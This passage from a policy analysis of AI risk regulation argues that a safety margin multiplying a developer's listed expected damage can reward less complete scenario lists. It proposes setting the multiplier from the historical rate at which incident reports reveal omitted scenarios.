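Choosing the margin requires a view about U, which the analyst doesn't know. One unlisted catastrophe with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and damage of $10 trillion adds $1 billion a year in expected damage, ten times the limit in the example. A developer might also use the same margin to cover several problems. If the listed risk triples because the model improves, a margin of three leaves nothing for missing scenarios.

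A margin that multiplies the listed total, L, can reward a shorter list. Suppose a rule requires three times L to stay below $100 million. A developer whose scenarios add up to $30 million passes, with a tripled total of $90 million. If a more careful search finds scenarios that add another $10 million, the tripled total rises to $120 million and the developer fails. The system is equally dangerous in both cases, but the less complete list gets a margin of $60 million instead of $80 million.

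The multiplier should therefore be larger when coverage is poorer, and the best evidence for its size would be a record of what earlier lists missed. If a third of the damage from past incidents came from scenarios that weren't on the list, multiplying L by 1.5 would correct for omissions at that rate. The European Commission says a margin should reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Developers must already describe the chain of events behind each serious incident they report. If they also recorded whether one of their scenarios had covered it, regulators would gradually be able to measure the rate of omission, at least for incidents smaller than a catastrophe.
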